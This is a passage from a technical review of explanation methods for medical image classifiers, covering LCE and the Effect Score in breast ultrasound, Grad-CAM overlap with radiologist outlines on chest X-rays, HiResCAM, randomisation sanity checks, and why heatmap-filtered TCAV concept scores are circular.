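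High confidence on a masked image is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. *Med-CAM* (2026), which searches for small regions that preserve a prediction, reports that a classifier of breast tissue slides was on average 85% confident on the original images and 96% on the masked ones. The removed tissue may have been distracting, as the paper implies, but the replacement pixels may also have raised the confidence. Repeating the test with several kinds of replacement pixels would help separate the two effects.

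### Insertion, Deletion and the Effect Score

Kong and colleagues tested LCE on a ResNet-50 classifier, a convolutional network with 50 layers, which they trained separately on two datasets. BUSI has 133 normal, 437 benign and 210 malignant images, and accuracy by class ranged from 75% to 89%. FG-US-B is a private set of 1,016 images with seven diagnoses confirmed by needle biopsy. Accuracy ranged from 31% for mastopathy, a benign change in breast tissue, to 94% for fibroadenoma, a common benign tumour. FG-US-B isn't among the datasets listed for SAM-Med2D, so it is the cleaner test.

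The evaluation starts from two standard measures of faithfulness, insertion and deletion. Insertion starts with a fully hidden image, reveals the regions in order of importance, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. Suppose three regions raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With equal steps, the area is 0.67. If the ranking were reversed and the probabilities were 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the area would be 0.33. Deletion starts with the full image and hides the most important regions first, so a lower score is better.

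An explanation that covers the whole image can do very well on Insertion, because its first step reveals everything. This happened when Kong and colleagues applied EAC to ultrasound. EAC had the best Insertion score on BUSI, 0.868, but its regions often covered nearly the entire scan. To penalise such explanations, they introduced the Effect Score. If *s* is the average share of the image that the explanation reveals, their definition amounts to:

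$$\text{Effect Score} = (1-s)\times\frac{\text{Insertion} + (1-\text{Deletion})}{2}$$

LCE had the highest Effect Score on both datasets. The table also gives the score without the size weight, which is the mean of Insertion and (1 − Deletion). DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares the network's activity on an image with its activity on a reference input.

| Method | BUSI: Effect Score | BUSI: no size weight | FG-US-B: Effect Score | FG-US-B: no size weight |
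|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCE | 0.557 | 0.642 | 0.495 | 0.629 |
| LIME | 0.507 | 0.575 | 0.313 | 0.481 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.417 | 0.644 | 0.332 | 0.484 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.373 | 0.573 | 0.345 | 0.531 |
| EAC | 0.177 | 0.659 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| SAM-Med2D without guides | 0.379 | 0.521 | 0.337 | 0.465 |

On BUSI, LCE's lead over Grad-CAM and EAC comes from the reward for small explanations. Without that reward, LCE and Grad-CAM score almost the same and EAC is slightly ahead. LCE does better than Grad-CAM on Insertion (0.759 against 0.718) but worse on Deletion, where lower is better (0.475 against 0.429).

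Because the Effect Score is weighted by size, dividing it by the unweighted score estimates how much of the image each method used. The average shares are roughly 13% for LCE, 12% for LIME, 35% for Grad-CAM and 73% for EAC. LCE matched Grad-CAM's unweighted score with regions about a third of the size. This helps a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan mattered, but it doesn't mean LCE is more faithful.

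Some penalty for size is reasonable, since an explanation that highlights everything is useless, but the exact form of this one is arbitrary. A perfect explanation covering 40% of the image, with Insertion of 1 and Deletion of 0, would get an Effect Score of 0.60. A mediocre one covering 10%, with Insertion of 0.7 and Deletion of 0.3, would get 0.63. The penalty lowers scores most for large lesions, because the correct region is itself large.

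The results on FG-US-B are stronger. Without the size weight, LCE is still well ahead of every method except EAC. Almost all of its lead over Grad-CAM comes from Insertion, where LCE scores 0.448 and Grad-CAM scores 0.162. A uniform guess across the seven classes would give each a probability of 0.143, so revealing the regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest did little to restore the original prediction.

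The Grad-CAM entry describes superpixels ranked by a heatmap, because Kong and colleagues divided the images into superpixels before testing the six standard attribution methods. LCE's better Insertion score may therefore partly reflect better outlines. The tests also suit LCE because it chooses regions by their Shapley values, which, like Insertion and Deletion, depend on how the prediction changes when regions appear or disappear. Kong and colleagues specify the noise fill only for the Shapley values. If they used black for Insertion and Deletion, the problem with benign images would affect those scores too.

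Sun and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for EAC on ImageNet photographs, where it scored 83.4 out of 100 on Insertion and LIME scored 76.6. Its lead on Deletion was small, at 23.8 compared with 25.3 for DeepLIFT. They had expected SAM to be less reliable on other kinds of images, and the ultrasound results support this.

### What the guidance contributes

The comparison with unguided SAM-Med2D is the most relevant to the heatmap filter. Adding the guides raised the unweighted score from 0.521 to 0.642 on BUSI and from 0.465 to 0.629 on FG-US-B. This score doesn't reward small explanations, so the gain is good evidence that guidance from attribution methods helps a segmentation model find regions that matter to the classifier.

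Kong and colleagues added the Grad-CAM points and the LIME boxes together and never tested either alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain is due to Grad-CAM. LIME hides parts of the image and measures how the prediction changes, so its boxes may already mark the regions that do well on Insertion and Deletion. Running LCE with only the points and then with only the boxes would show how much each contributes.

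Another useful control would be to prompt SAM-Med2D with random points inside the lesion. The model has learned to outline lesions, and breast classifiers usually rely on lesions. If random points worked as well as points from Grad-CAM, the heatmap would be contributing a rough location and nothing more specific about the classifier.

LCE in its full form cannot explain a commercial system that returns only a diagnosis, because Grad-CAM needs the classifier's gradients and feature maps. Kong and colleagues describe LCE as suitable for any black-box classifier, but this is true only of LIME and Shapley values, which need just the classifier's outputs.

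### The sonographers' ranking

Kong and colleagues also asked five experienced sonographers to rank explanations from LCE and six attribution methods. The sonographers saw the scan, the classifier's prediction, the true diagnosis and the seven explanations in random order, without method names. They ranked explanations higher if the highlighted region contributed more to the diagnosis and was easier to understand. The table shows how often each method ranked first, averaged over the five sonographers.

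| Dataset | LCE | GradSHAP | IntGrad | DeepLIFT | Grad-CAM | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUSI | 64 | 56 | 54 | 45 | 45 | 30 | 28 |
| FG-US-B | 52 | 32 | 34 | 30 | 38 | 40 | 29 |

LCE came first more often than any other method on both datasets, but only about 20% of the time on each. If all seven methods were equally good, each would come first about 14% of the time. On BUSI, LCE was only slightly ahead of GradSHAP. In Sun and colleagues' study of photographs, by contrast, participants preferred EAC for 137 of the 184 images on which they reached a majority. Kong and colleagues left EAC, LCE's predecessor, out of the sonographers' comparison, so there is no direct evidence that LCE's regions are easier to understand than EAC's.

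The result is also limited because the samples came from the benign, fibroadenoma and mastitis classes, none of which is cancer. Malignant masses tend to have irregular margins, which are harder to outline and matter more for treatment. The sonographers knew the true diagnosis and would probably have liked a clean outline of the lesion whether or not the classifier had used it, so their ranking measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

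Kong and colleagues retrained the classifier with between two and seven diagnoses from FG-US-B and compared its explanations for the same scan. With four diagnoses, it misclassified the scan and the explanation became less distinct. They suggest that the classifier had failed to identify the lesion. This single example cannot establish whether unclear regions generally accompany errors, which would make them a useful warning.

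### Related work and newer segmentation models

Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) had already combined class heatmaps with SAM in breast ultrasound, in *Morphology-Enhanced CAM-Guided SAM for Weakly Supervised Breast Lesion Segmentation*. They used class activation maps to locate lesions and SAM to outline them, which avoids the need for hand-drawn training masks. They wanted the mask to match the lesion, so correcting the classifier's mistakes would improve their result, whereas in an explanation it would hide those mistakes.

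Newer segmentation models make it easier to outline a lesion without using the classifier. *SAM 3* (2025) accepts short noun phrases as prompts, and *MedSAM3* (2025) adapts this approach to medical images. *Enhancing MedSAM with a Lightweight Box Predictor for Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) generates box prompts automatically. Both medical models use BUSI. If such a model replaced LCE's prompts, anatomy alone would define the foreground. The outlines might improve, but they could exclude shortcuts the classifier uses, as a lung mask does on a chest X-ray.

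*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes concept explanations as largely underexplored in ultrasound. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews 78 studies, of which 48 used class activation maps such as Grad-CAM and six used concepts. Only 22 measured faithfulness, and four had evidence from users that explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them judge when to trust the system.

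Like Zhao and colleagues, other researchers build the concepts into the classifier. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that predicts features from BI-RADS, the standard vocabulary radiologists use for breast images, before it predicts cancer. A radiologist can correct a wrong feature and see the diagnosis change. Such corrections raised the area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well the network ranks cancers above other lesions, from 0.876 to 0.885. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) continues this approach. A hospital with an ordinary classifier would have to replace it to benefit from such networks.

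## Chest X-rays: how much of the disease a heatmap covers

Kong and colleagues measured whether LCE's regions restored a prediction, but not how much of each lesion the regions covered. Several public collections of chest X-rays include regions marked by radiologists, and researchers have compared such regions with Grad-CAM heatmaps. These comparisons did not involve concept extraction, but they indicate what a heatmap filter would have kept and deleted.

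### Two filter errors and two measures of overlap

A filter can delete diseased tissue or keep healthy tissue. Let *D* be the region a radiologist marked, *M* the region the mask keeps, and |*D*| the area of *D*. The two errors are:

$$\text{diseased area deleted} = 1-\frac{|M\cap D|}{|D|} \qquad \text{healthy share of the mask} = 1-\frac{|M\cap D|}{|M|}$$

The two fractions on the right are called recall and precision. Many studies instead report intersection over union (IoU), which is the area that the two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

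$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M\cap D|}{|M\cup D|}$$

IoU is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Like the Dice score, it combines both errors in one number, so you can't tell from it which error a filter made.

Suppose a filter keeps an 80 × 80 pixel square of a 224 × 224 pixel image. In one X-ray, the finding is a 20 × 20 pixel nodule at the centre of the square. In another, it is an enlarged heart measuring 120 × 90 pixels, and the square covers an 80 × 75 pixel area in the middle of the heart.

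| | Nodule | Enlarged heart |
|---|---|---|
| Area of the finding (pixels) | 400 | 10,800 |
| Area of the mask (pixels) | 6,400 | 6,400 |
| Shared area (pixels) | 400 | 6,000 |
| IoU | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Diseased area deleted | 0% | 44% |
| Healthy share of the mask | 94% | 6% |

The heart has a much better IoU than the nodule, but its mask does more harm because it deletes the left and right edges of the heart. Those edges show how wide the heart is, and ACE could not form a concept from them. The nodule's mask deletes no disease, and concepts from the healthy tissue it keeps may still get a low TCAV score.

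Small findings are also easier to lose when the heatmap is misplaced. If the square moves 50 pixels sideways (about one and a half cells of a 7 × 7 heatmap), the filter deletes the whole nodule, while the same shift would leave about a third of the heart.

Hit rate, a more lenient measure, is the share of findings for which the heatmap's brightest point lies inside the marked region. Large findings are easier to hit, since a random point in the image would land on this heart 22% of the time and on the nodule 0.8% of the time.

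A hit does not guarantee a good mask, because the brightest point doesn't determine how far the bright area extends. Two heatmaps can have the same brightest point while one fades within a few pixels and the other stays bright across half the chest. The same threshold τ would produce a tiny mask from the first and a huge mask from the second. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows an X-ray with fluid around the lung where the heatmap scores a hit but the IoU is only 0.078. If that mask contained all the fluid, 92% of its area would be something else.

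### Heatmaps compared with radiologists

Saporta and colleagues tested seven attribution methods on X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. They studied nine abnormalities, plus support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three other radiologists drew their own, which gave a human benchmark for the heatmaps. The researchers released some of these outlines as a dataset called CheXlocalize.

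Otsu's method turned each heatmap into a mask by choosing the threshold that best separates bright pixels from dark ones. Outlines were compared only where the classifier had correctly detected the finding. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers, generally located findings best.

Averaged over the ten labels, Grad-CAM's IoU was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hit rate was 29% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, where IoU was 76% lower and hit rate 66% lower. Grad-CAM generally fell furthest behind on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places on the same X-ray. A filter would therefore be least reliable for findings such as small lesions, which most need one because they are the easiest to lose among background segments.

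Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the benchmark radiologists for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). For consolidation, the difference was 56%. These findings often have vague edges, so the two groups of radiologists may have disagreed about where to draw them.

An accurate classifier can still produce an inaccurate mask. For support devices, the area under the ROC curve was 0.969, among the highest of the ten labels, but IoU was 0.163 and the hit rate was 0.357. At that IoU, a mask that covered a whole device would be 84% other material. If the mask instead missed as much device area as it wrongly included, it would delete 72% of the device, and 72% of what it kept would be something else.

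An ordinary filter that uses a single network would probably perform worse than these results suggest. Saporta and colleagues combined 30 networks in each classifier, and when they used only one, IoU fell for all ten labels. In their study, Grad-CAM also located findings better when the classifier was more confident. A researcher could therefore reduce filter errors by extracting concepts only from confidently classified images, but this would leave out the difficult cases.

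Newer results follow the same pattern. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. On 520 findings from CheXpert, the brightest Grad-CAM point was inside the radiologists' outline for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked a single point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

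Hit rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of finding. DenseNet-121's hit rate was 96.4% for enlarged hearts in X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data, but 5.3% for thickening of the membrane around the lungs in X-rays from Hanoi.

A test by Chapagai and colleagues suggests that the classifier's confidence is a better basis than the heatmap's appearance for choosing images, although the test concerned wrong predictions rather than wrong outlines. They measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest and how far the classifier's score was from its decision threshold, then compared how well each measure separated correct detections from false alarms. At the training hospital, the area under the ROC curve for DenseNet-121 was 0.484 for heatmap concentration, where 0.5 is chance, and 0.646 for distance from the threshold. In the X-rays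 from Hanoi, the figures were 0.618 and 0.685.

### Choosing the threshold

Adjusting τ can shift the balance between the two errors, but it cannot correct a heatmap that highlights the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues repeated their comparison using a threshold for each finding, chosen on separate images to maximise IoU, and reached similar conclusions.

*CLARiTy* (Statheros, Wang and Klein, 2025) achieved larger gains by also changing the classifier. It uses a vision transformer that learns from anatomical masks to suppress background. The boxes come from the model's own attention maps instead of Grad-CAM, and the rule for turning a map into a box is fitted separately for each finding. A predicted box counts as correct if its IoU with the radiologist's box is at least 0.5. By this standard, CLARiTy located 15.4% of nodules, while no method compared with it located more than 1.3%.

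Even with this improvement, CLARiTy failed on more than five in six nodules. A failure doesn't always mean that a filter would delete the nodule, since the mask in the nodule example kept all of it with an IoU of only 0.06. CLARiTy's maps also cannot explain a different classifier, because they reflect what CLARiTy itself learned. But a researcher with some marked X-rays could borrow its fitting step to choose a separate τ for each diagnosis, and could aim to limit the diseased area deleted instead of maximising IoU.

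### A mask that ignores the image

Disease tends to appear in certain parts of the chest, so a heatmap can overlap with it without being specific to the patient. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) checked for this with a baseline. They averaged all the marked regions from their training and validation images and used the average as the "heatmap" for every new X-ray.

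They compared this average mask with eight attribution methods on two public datasets. One had outlines of pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had boxes around pneumonia. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds, so the results don't depend on a particular τ.

For pneumothorax, the average mask scored 0.142, and Grad-CAM's score was not significantly different. A U-Net trained on the outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia, the average mask scored 0.465, higher than Grad-CAM and every other attribution method except XRAI. XRAI, which ranks whole regions instead of single pixels, scored 0.519. RetinaNet, a network trained to draw boxes, scored 0.596.

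A filter that applied the same template to every X-ray would therefore have kept the diseased area about as well as Grad-CAM, or better. Such a template can't explain a classifier, because it doesn't depend on the classifier. Moderate overlap with disease is thus weak evidence that a heatmap marks what matters in an individual image. Studies of heatmap filters should include such a template as a control.

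Arun and colleagues recommend detection or segmentation networks for locating disease. In concept extraction, these networks would keep more of the disease in the foreground, but like any anatomical foreground, theirs can exclude shortcuts the classifier uses.

The researchers also trained Inception-V3 twice on each dataset and compared the heatmaps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no similar structure. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM's average similarity was below 0.5, although the two networks classified almost equally well, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.889 and 0.907. Two separately trained U-Nets had a similarity of 0.976. On pneumonia, Grad-CAM's similarity was above 0.5 but below RetinaNet's 0.802.

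Retraining a classifier could therefore change which tissue concepts are extracted from, even if its accuracy hardly changes. Two networks can learn to use different evidence, so this isn't necessarily a fault in Grad-CAM. The heatmaps' coarse 10 × 10 grid may also exaggerate the difference, as Arun and colleagues note that a change in one cell can alter a large part of the enlarged map. Grad-CAM did pass their test of sensitivity to the network's weights, because its heatmaps changed substantially when they replaced the trained weights with random ones.

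### Do deeper networks give better masks?

The choice of network also affects the mask. Qiu, Rivaz and Xiao (*Is visual explanation with Grad-CAM more reliable for deeper neural networks?*, 2023) trained nine networks to detect pneumothorax on the same public collection that Arun and colleagues used. They rescaled every heatmap to run from 0 to 1, then subtracted its average value outside the radiologists' outline from its average value inside. A difference of 1 would be ideal, and 0 would mean that the heatmap was, on average, no brighter over the disease than elsewhere.

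| Network | Accuracy | Inside minus outside |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 83.7% | 0.186 |
| VGG-19 | 83.2% | 0.166 |
| ResNet-18 | 87.6% | 0.162 |
| ResNet-34 | 87.2% | 0.133 |
| ResNet-50 | 88.2% | 0.142 |
| ResNet-101 | 87.6% | 0.183 |
| ViT small | 85.8% | 0.052 |
| ViT base | 86.2% | 0.081 |
| ViT large | 84.4% | 0.051 |

The numbers after VGG and ResNet give the number of layers, and ViT stands for vision transformer. Depth had no consistent effect. ResNet-101 did significantly better than ResNet-34, but VGG-16 matched ResNet-101 with far fewer layers. VGG-16 also had the highest difference, despite being one of the least accurate classifiers. The transformers' heatmaps were more scattered, so a filter that used Grad-CAM on a transformer would keep more irrelevant tissue.

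The results varied widely between patients, which the averages don't show. Every network had at least one X-ray whose heatmap was brighter outside the pneumothorax than inside it. For ResNet-34, the lowest difference (inside minus outside) was −0.452. A filter would probably delete most of the disease from such an image.

Qiu and colleagues also calculated the share of the bright area inside the outline, which is the precision of a filter mask, and summed it over a range of thresholds. ResNet-101 had the best result, 0.0319. If the thresholds covered the full range from 0 to 1, only about 3% of an average mask was pneumothorax.

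### A poor heatmap or different evidence

Low overlap has two possible causes. The classifier may use the disease while Grad-CAM highlights the wrong place, in which case the filter deletes the evidence the classifier uses. Or the classifier may use something else, such as a chest tube, and the heatmap may show this correctly. The filter would then delete the disease but keep what the classifier uses, so the concepts could still be faithful. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show which cause is responsible.

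To separate them, a researcher has to find out, without relying on the heatmap, what the model uses. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* by editing the X-rays. They studied vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, rather than ordinary classifiers. The questions were about whether a particular finding was present, and radiologists had already drawn a box around each finding.

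The researchers kept only the questions that a model answered correctly. They then used RadEdit, an image-editing model, to remove the finding from the marked region, and kept a question only if the answer changed. Finally, they edited the rest of the image and kept the question only if the answer stayed the same. The model needed the marked region to answer the remaining questions, so a heatmap that missed that region was wrong.

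Six models produced 1,880 such cases when they answered directly. The table gives the two filter errors, calculated from Grad-CAM's average recall and precision on three datasets.

| Dataset | IoU | Diseased area deleted | Kept area outside the marked region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 0.34 | 19% | 55% |
| PadChest-GR | 0.20 | 22% | 74% |
| VinDR-CXR | 0.09 | 31% | 88% |

Grad-CAM kept most of each marked region, but only by also keeping a large area around it. Another method, gradient-weighted attention, kept practically all of the marked regions, and its precision was only three to six percentage points lower. Grad-CAM therefore lost a fifth to a third of the marked area while removing little else.

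A real filter would probably delete more, because a VRX mask keeps only the bright pixels, whereas Xiong and colleagues drew boxes around the brightest parts of each heatmap. However, the radiologists' boxes include some healthy tissue at the corners, so not all of the deleted area was diseased. The figures may not apply to convolutional classifiers, for which Grad-CAM was designed, but the editing test would still work on them. A researcher could remove a finding, check whether the class score falls, and calculate the filter errors only for the images where it does.

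The test also rejected most of the correct answers. About a third passed for the best combination of model and dataset, and fewer than 4% passed for the worst. Some of these models may have used evidence outside the box. Others may have tended to answer yes, which was correct whenever the question was about a finding that radiologists had marked. An imperfect edit could also leave traces of the disease. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every correct prediction was based on what is inside the radiologist's box.

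Xiong and colleagues' method, MedFocus, starts from anatomy instead of a heatmap. It outlines 11 regions, such as the heart and each lung, blacks out each one and some combinations of them, and selects the region or combination whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. On ImaGenome, MedFocus kept about as much of the marked area as Grad-CAM, and 35% of its selection was outside that area, compared with 55% for Grad-CAM. ImaGenome suits the method because the list of 11 regions also came from that dataset. On VinDR-CXR, 84% of the selected area was still outside the marked regions, since selecting the correct lung does little to isolate a nodule inside it.

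## When the heatmap misreports the classifier, and why reusing it is circular

When a heatmap misses the disease, the cause may be Grad-CAM itself, which gives each feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that this averaging can make the heatmap highlight places that did not raise the class score.

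### How averaging gradients moves the evidence

Take a network that multiplies each value in its last feature map by a separate weight and adds up the products to get the class score. The gradient at each position is then that position's weight. Suppose the network has one feature map with two positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 4 | |
| Gradient | 3 | −1 | |
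| True contribution (value × gradient) | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM (value × average gradient) | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The class score is 2. Position 1 provides all the support for the class, and position 2 counts against it. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to get a weight of 1, so its heatmap is (2, 4), which makes position 2 look twice as important as position 1. A heatmap filter with a threshold of 2.4, which is 60% of the maximum, deletes position 1, the only evidence for the class, and keeps position 2. A threshold of 2 or less would keep both positions, but no threshold would keep only position 1.

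Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, multiplies each feature value by the gradient at the same position before adding up the maps. In the notation used earlier for Grad-CAM:

$$L^c(i,j) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k g^k(i,j)\,A^k(i,j)\right)$$

In the example, this gives 6 and 0. Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM shows exactly which positions raised the score in any convolutional network that passes its last feature maps straight to one fully connected layer.

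The two methods agree if the network averages each feature map and passes the averages to a linear layer. Every position in a map then has the same gradient, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin list ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets as examples. The breast ultrasound study used a ResNet-50 and the CheXpert comparison used a DenseNet-121. The standard versions of both have this structure, so gradient averaging probably doesn't explain why the CheXpert heatmaps covered support devices so poorly. For networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, neither method is guaranteed to show the regions the classifier used.

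Even if the heatmap represents the last layer exactly, filtering the image with it can remove pixels that helped to produce a highlighted value. Each value in that layer depends on a much larger area of the image than the heatmap cell that represents it, and the filter may black out neighbouring cells that cover part of that area.

### The less faithful map can look better

Draelos and Carin compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on everyday photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012, using versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step. HiResCAM matched the true contributions exactly, as the proof requires, while Grad-CAM differed from them for all 20 classes. Yet Grad-CAM overlapped slightly better with the objects. With the best threshold for each class, its mean IoU on the ResNet was 0.318, against HiResCAM's 0.291. Online workers who compared 250 pairs of maps also judged Grad-CAM's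 highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin therefore reject IoU as a measure of whether an explanation is correct.

Their medical examples come from RAD-ChestCT, a collection of 36,316 chest CT scans labelled for 83 abnormalities. For two lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the body wall and the heart. A filter based on Grad-CAM would have taken concepts from the wrong structures, and a researcher might have concluded that the classifier was using a shortcut. Two chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

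HiResCAM may also be too fine for a filter. In *Seg-XRes-CAM*, Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau pool the gradients over windows of adjustable size. A window of one position gives HiResCAM, and averaging over a window as large as the feature map gives Grad-CAM. They masked images at a threshold of 0.2 and checked whether a segmentation network still outlined the same object. In their examples, max pooling kept more of the image than mean pooling and preserved the outline better. The finest maps tended to leave too little of the image for the network to work with. ACE would have the same difficulty if a filter left it only scattered fragments.

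### Randomisation tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution methods depend on the trained classifier. They replaced its weights with random numbers, either cumulatively from the output back towards the input or in one layer at a time. They also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. If a method produces much the same map before and after such changes, its maps cannot explain what the classifier learned.

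Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed in both the weight test and the label test. Randomizing the weights barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation or from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. This is a concern for the cornea study by Fang and colleagues, who used guided backpropagation for one of the three maps they chose patches with. By structural similarity, however, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception-V3 also stayed close to the originals, much like those of the two methods that failed.

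*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) later repeated the image tests and supported part of this result, finding that all the methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed, so failing the original test may partly reflect the choice of images.

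Passing a randomization test is also weak evidence that a heatmap is accurate. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that maps of random noise easily score well, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, describes the tests as necessary but not sufficient. The two-position example would also pass, even though its heatmap highlights the wrong position. If random weights changed its gradients from (3, −1) to (−2, −1), the heatmap would change from (2, 4) to (0, 0).

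### Recent tests on medical images

A heatmap that passes randomisation tests may still not reliably outperform random maps at identifying the parts of an image a classifier uses. Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, trained classifiers to recognise tetralogy of Fallot, a heart defect present from birth, in heart scans of 84 children. Grad-CAM passed both randomisation tests. The researchers then removed or restored parts of the scans in the order given by the heatmap, and compared the results with those for random maps of the same resolution. They made eight comparisons, one for deletion and one for insertion in each of four heart regions. Grad-CAM was significantly better than the random maps in two, significantly worse in two and indistinguishable in four.

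The classifier was a ResNet-18, which averages its feature maps, so gradient averaging could not have caused this result. Its heatmap had 16 cells, each about a quarter of the region's width, which is too coarse to locate a small defect in an infant's heart. Grad-CAM still beat a simple blob at the centre of the region in all eight comparisons, seven of them significantly, so its maps contained some information about location.

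Heatmaps did better on mammograms. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) tested Grad-CAM and two other methods with three types of convolutional network on 1,345 mammogram views showing cancer. It replaced between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. In 94 to 99% of views, the malignancy score fell further when the most highlighted pixels were replaced first than when the least highlighted were. This is an easier test than a comparison with random maps, because the least highlighted pixels may be plain fatty tissue.

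The same audit suggests that a filter would be most likely to lose cancers in dense breasts and those that appear as calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks. Grad-CAM's brightest point was on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 58% of views of less dense breasts, but only 44% of views of dense breasts. Much of the difference arose because dense breasts more often contained calcifications. Across the three attribution methods, the ratio of highlighting inside the lesion to highlighting outside it was about 3.5 times lower for calcifications than for solid masses. The classifiers also relied less on the lesions in dense breasts, so some heatmaps that missed the cancer may accurately show what the classifiers used.

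A heatmap that overlaps more with the disease isn't necessarily more faithful to the classifier. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on 3,064 brain scans to distinguish three types of tumour. They trained it once normally and once with an extra objective that rewarded Grad-CAM heatmaps for moving with the image when it was flipped or cropped. The heatmap's brightest point was inside the tumour for 27% of images with the first network and 36% with the second. The Insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but Deletion worsened from 0.36 to 0.41 and a third removal measure stayed at 0.57. A filter based on the second network would keep more tumour, but these results don't establish that it would keep more of the evidence the network uses.

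### How the filter can determine the concept score

Even if a heatmap is exact, using it to choose concepts and then scoring those concepts with TCAV is circular, because under simple conditions the choice guarantees a high score. This argument is a derivation from the Grad-CAM and TCAV formulas, not a published finding.

Assume again that the network averages its feature maps and passes the averages to a linear layer. Let *a* be the vector of channel values at one position, and let *w* be the layer's weights for the class. Grad-CAM's heatmap value at that position is *w · a*, up to a constant factor and with negative values set to zero. The filter keeps the position only if the heatmap value is at least the threshold τ.

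Now let *m_S* be the average features of the selected regions in a concept and *m_R* the average features of random regions. The simplest concept vector is the difference between them, *v = m_S − m_R*. The gradient of the class score with respect to the averaged features is *w*, so the sensitivity to the concept is:

$$S = w\cdot v = w\cdot m_S - w\cdot m_R \geq \tau - w\cdot m_R$$

The term *w · m_S* is the average heatmap value of the selected regions. It can't be below τ, because the filter removed every region below τ. If the random regions average less than τ, the sensitivity must be positive. Scaling the vector to length one does not change the sign of the sensitivity.

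For example, suppose the weights are (2, −1), the selected regions average (3, 1) and the random regions average (1, 2). The concept vector is the difference between these averages, (2, −1), and the sensitivity is 2 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 5. The heatmap gives the same result without a concept vector, since its values average 5 in the selected regions and 0 in the random ones.

Clustering does not avoid the problem. Suppose the selected regions form two equal clusters, mass margins with average features (4, 1) and pieces of rib with (2, 1). Their average heatmap values are 7 and 3, so both can pass a threshold of 2. Their sensitivities are also 7 and 3. Because both are positive and the gradient is the same for every image, both concepts get the highest possible TCAV score, 1. Kim and colleagues' significance test would not help, because repeating the calculation with other random regions gives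 the same result whenever those regions average below τ.

In this setting, TCAV can no longer reject background as it rejected the asphalt behind the police van. A concept may still be worth looking at, but its high score is not a second piece of evidence that the classifier uses it. Chapagai and colleagues similarly note that the heatmap in networks of this type is an exact rearrangement of the class score, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision it explains.

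The guarantee weakens in an ordinary ACE run. ACE feeds each segment to the network without the rest of the scan, which can change the segment's features. If they changed from (3, 1) in the full scan to (1, 3) when the segment is shown alone, the weighted sum would drop from 5 to −1, and the sensitivity would become negative. At earlier layers, the gradient also varies between images, so a concept's sensitivity can be positive for some images and negative for others.

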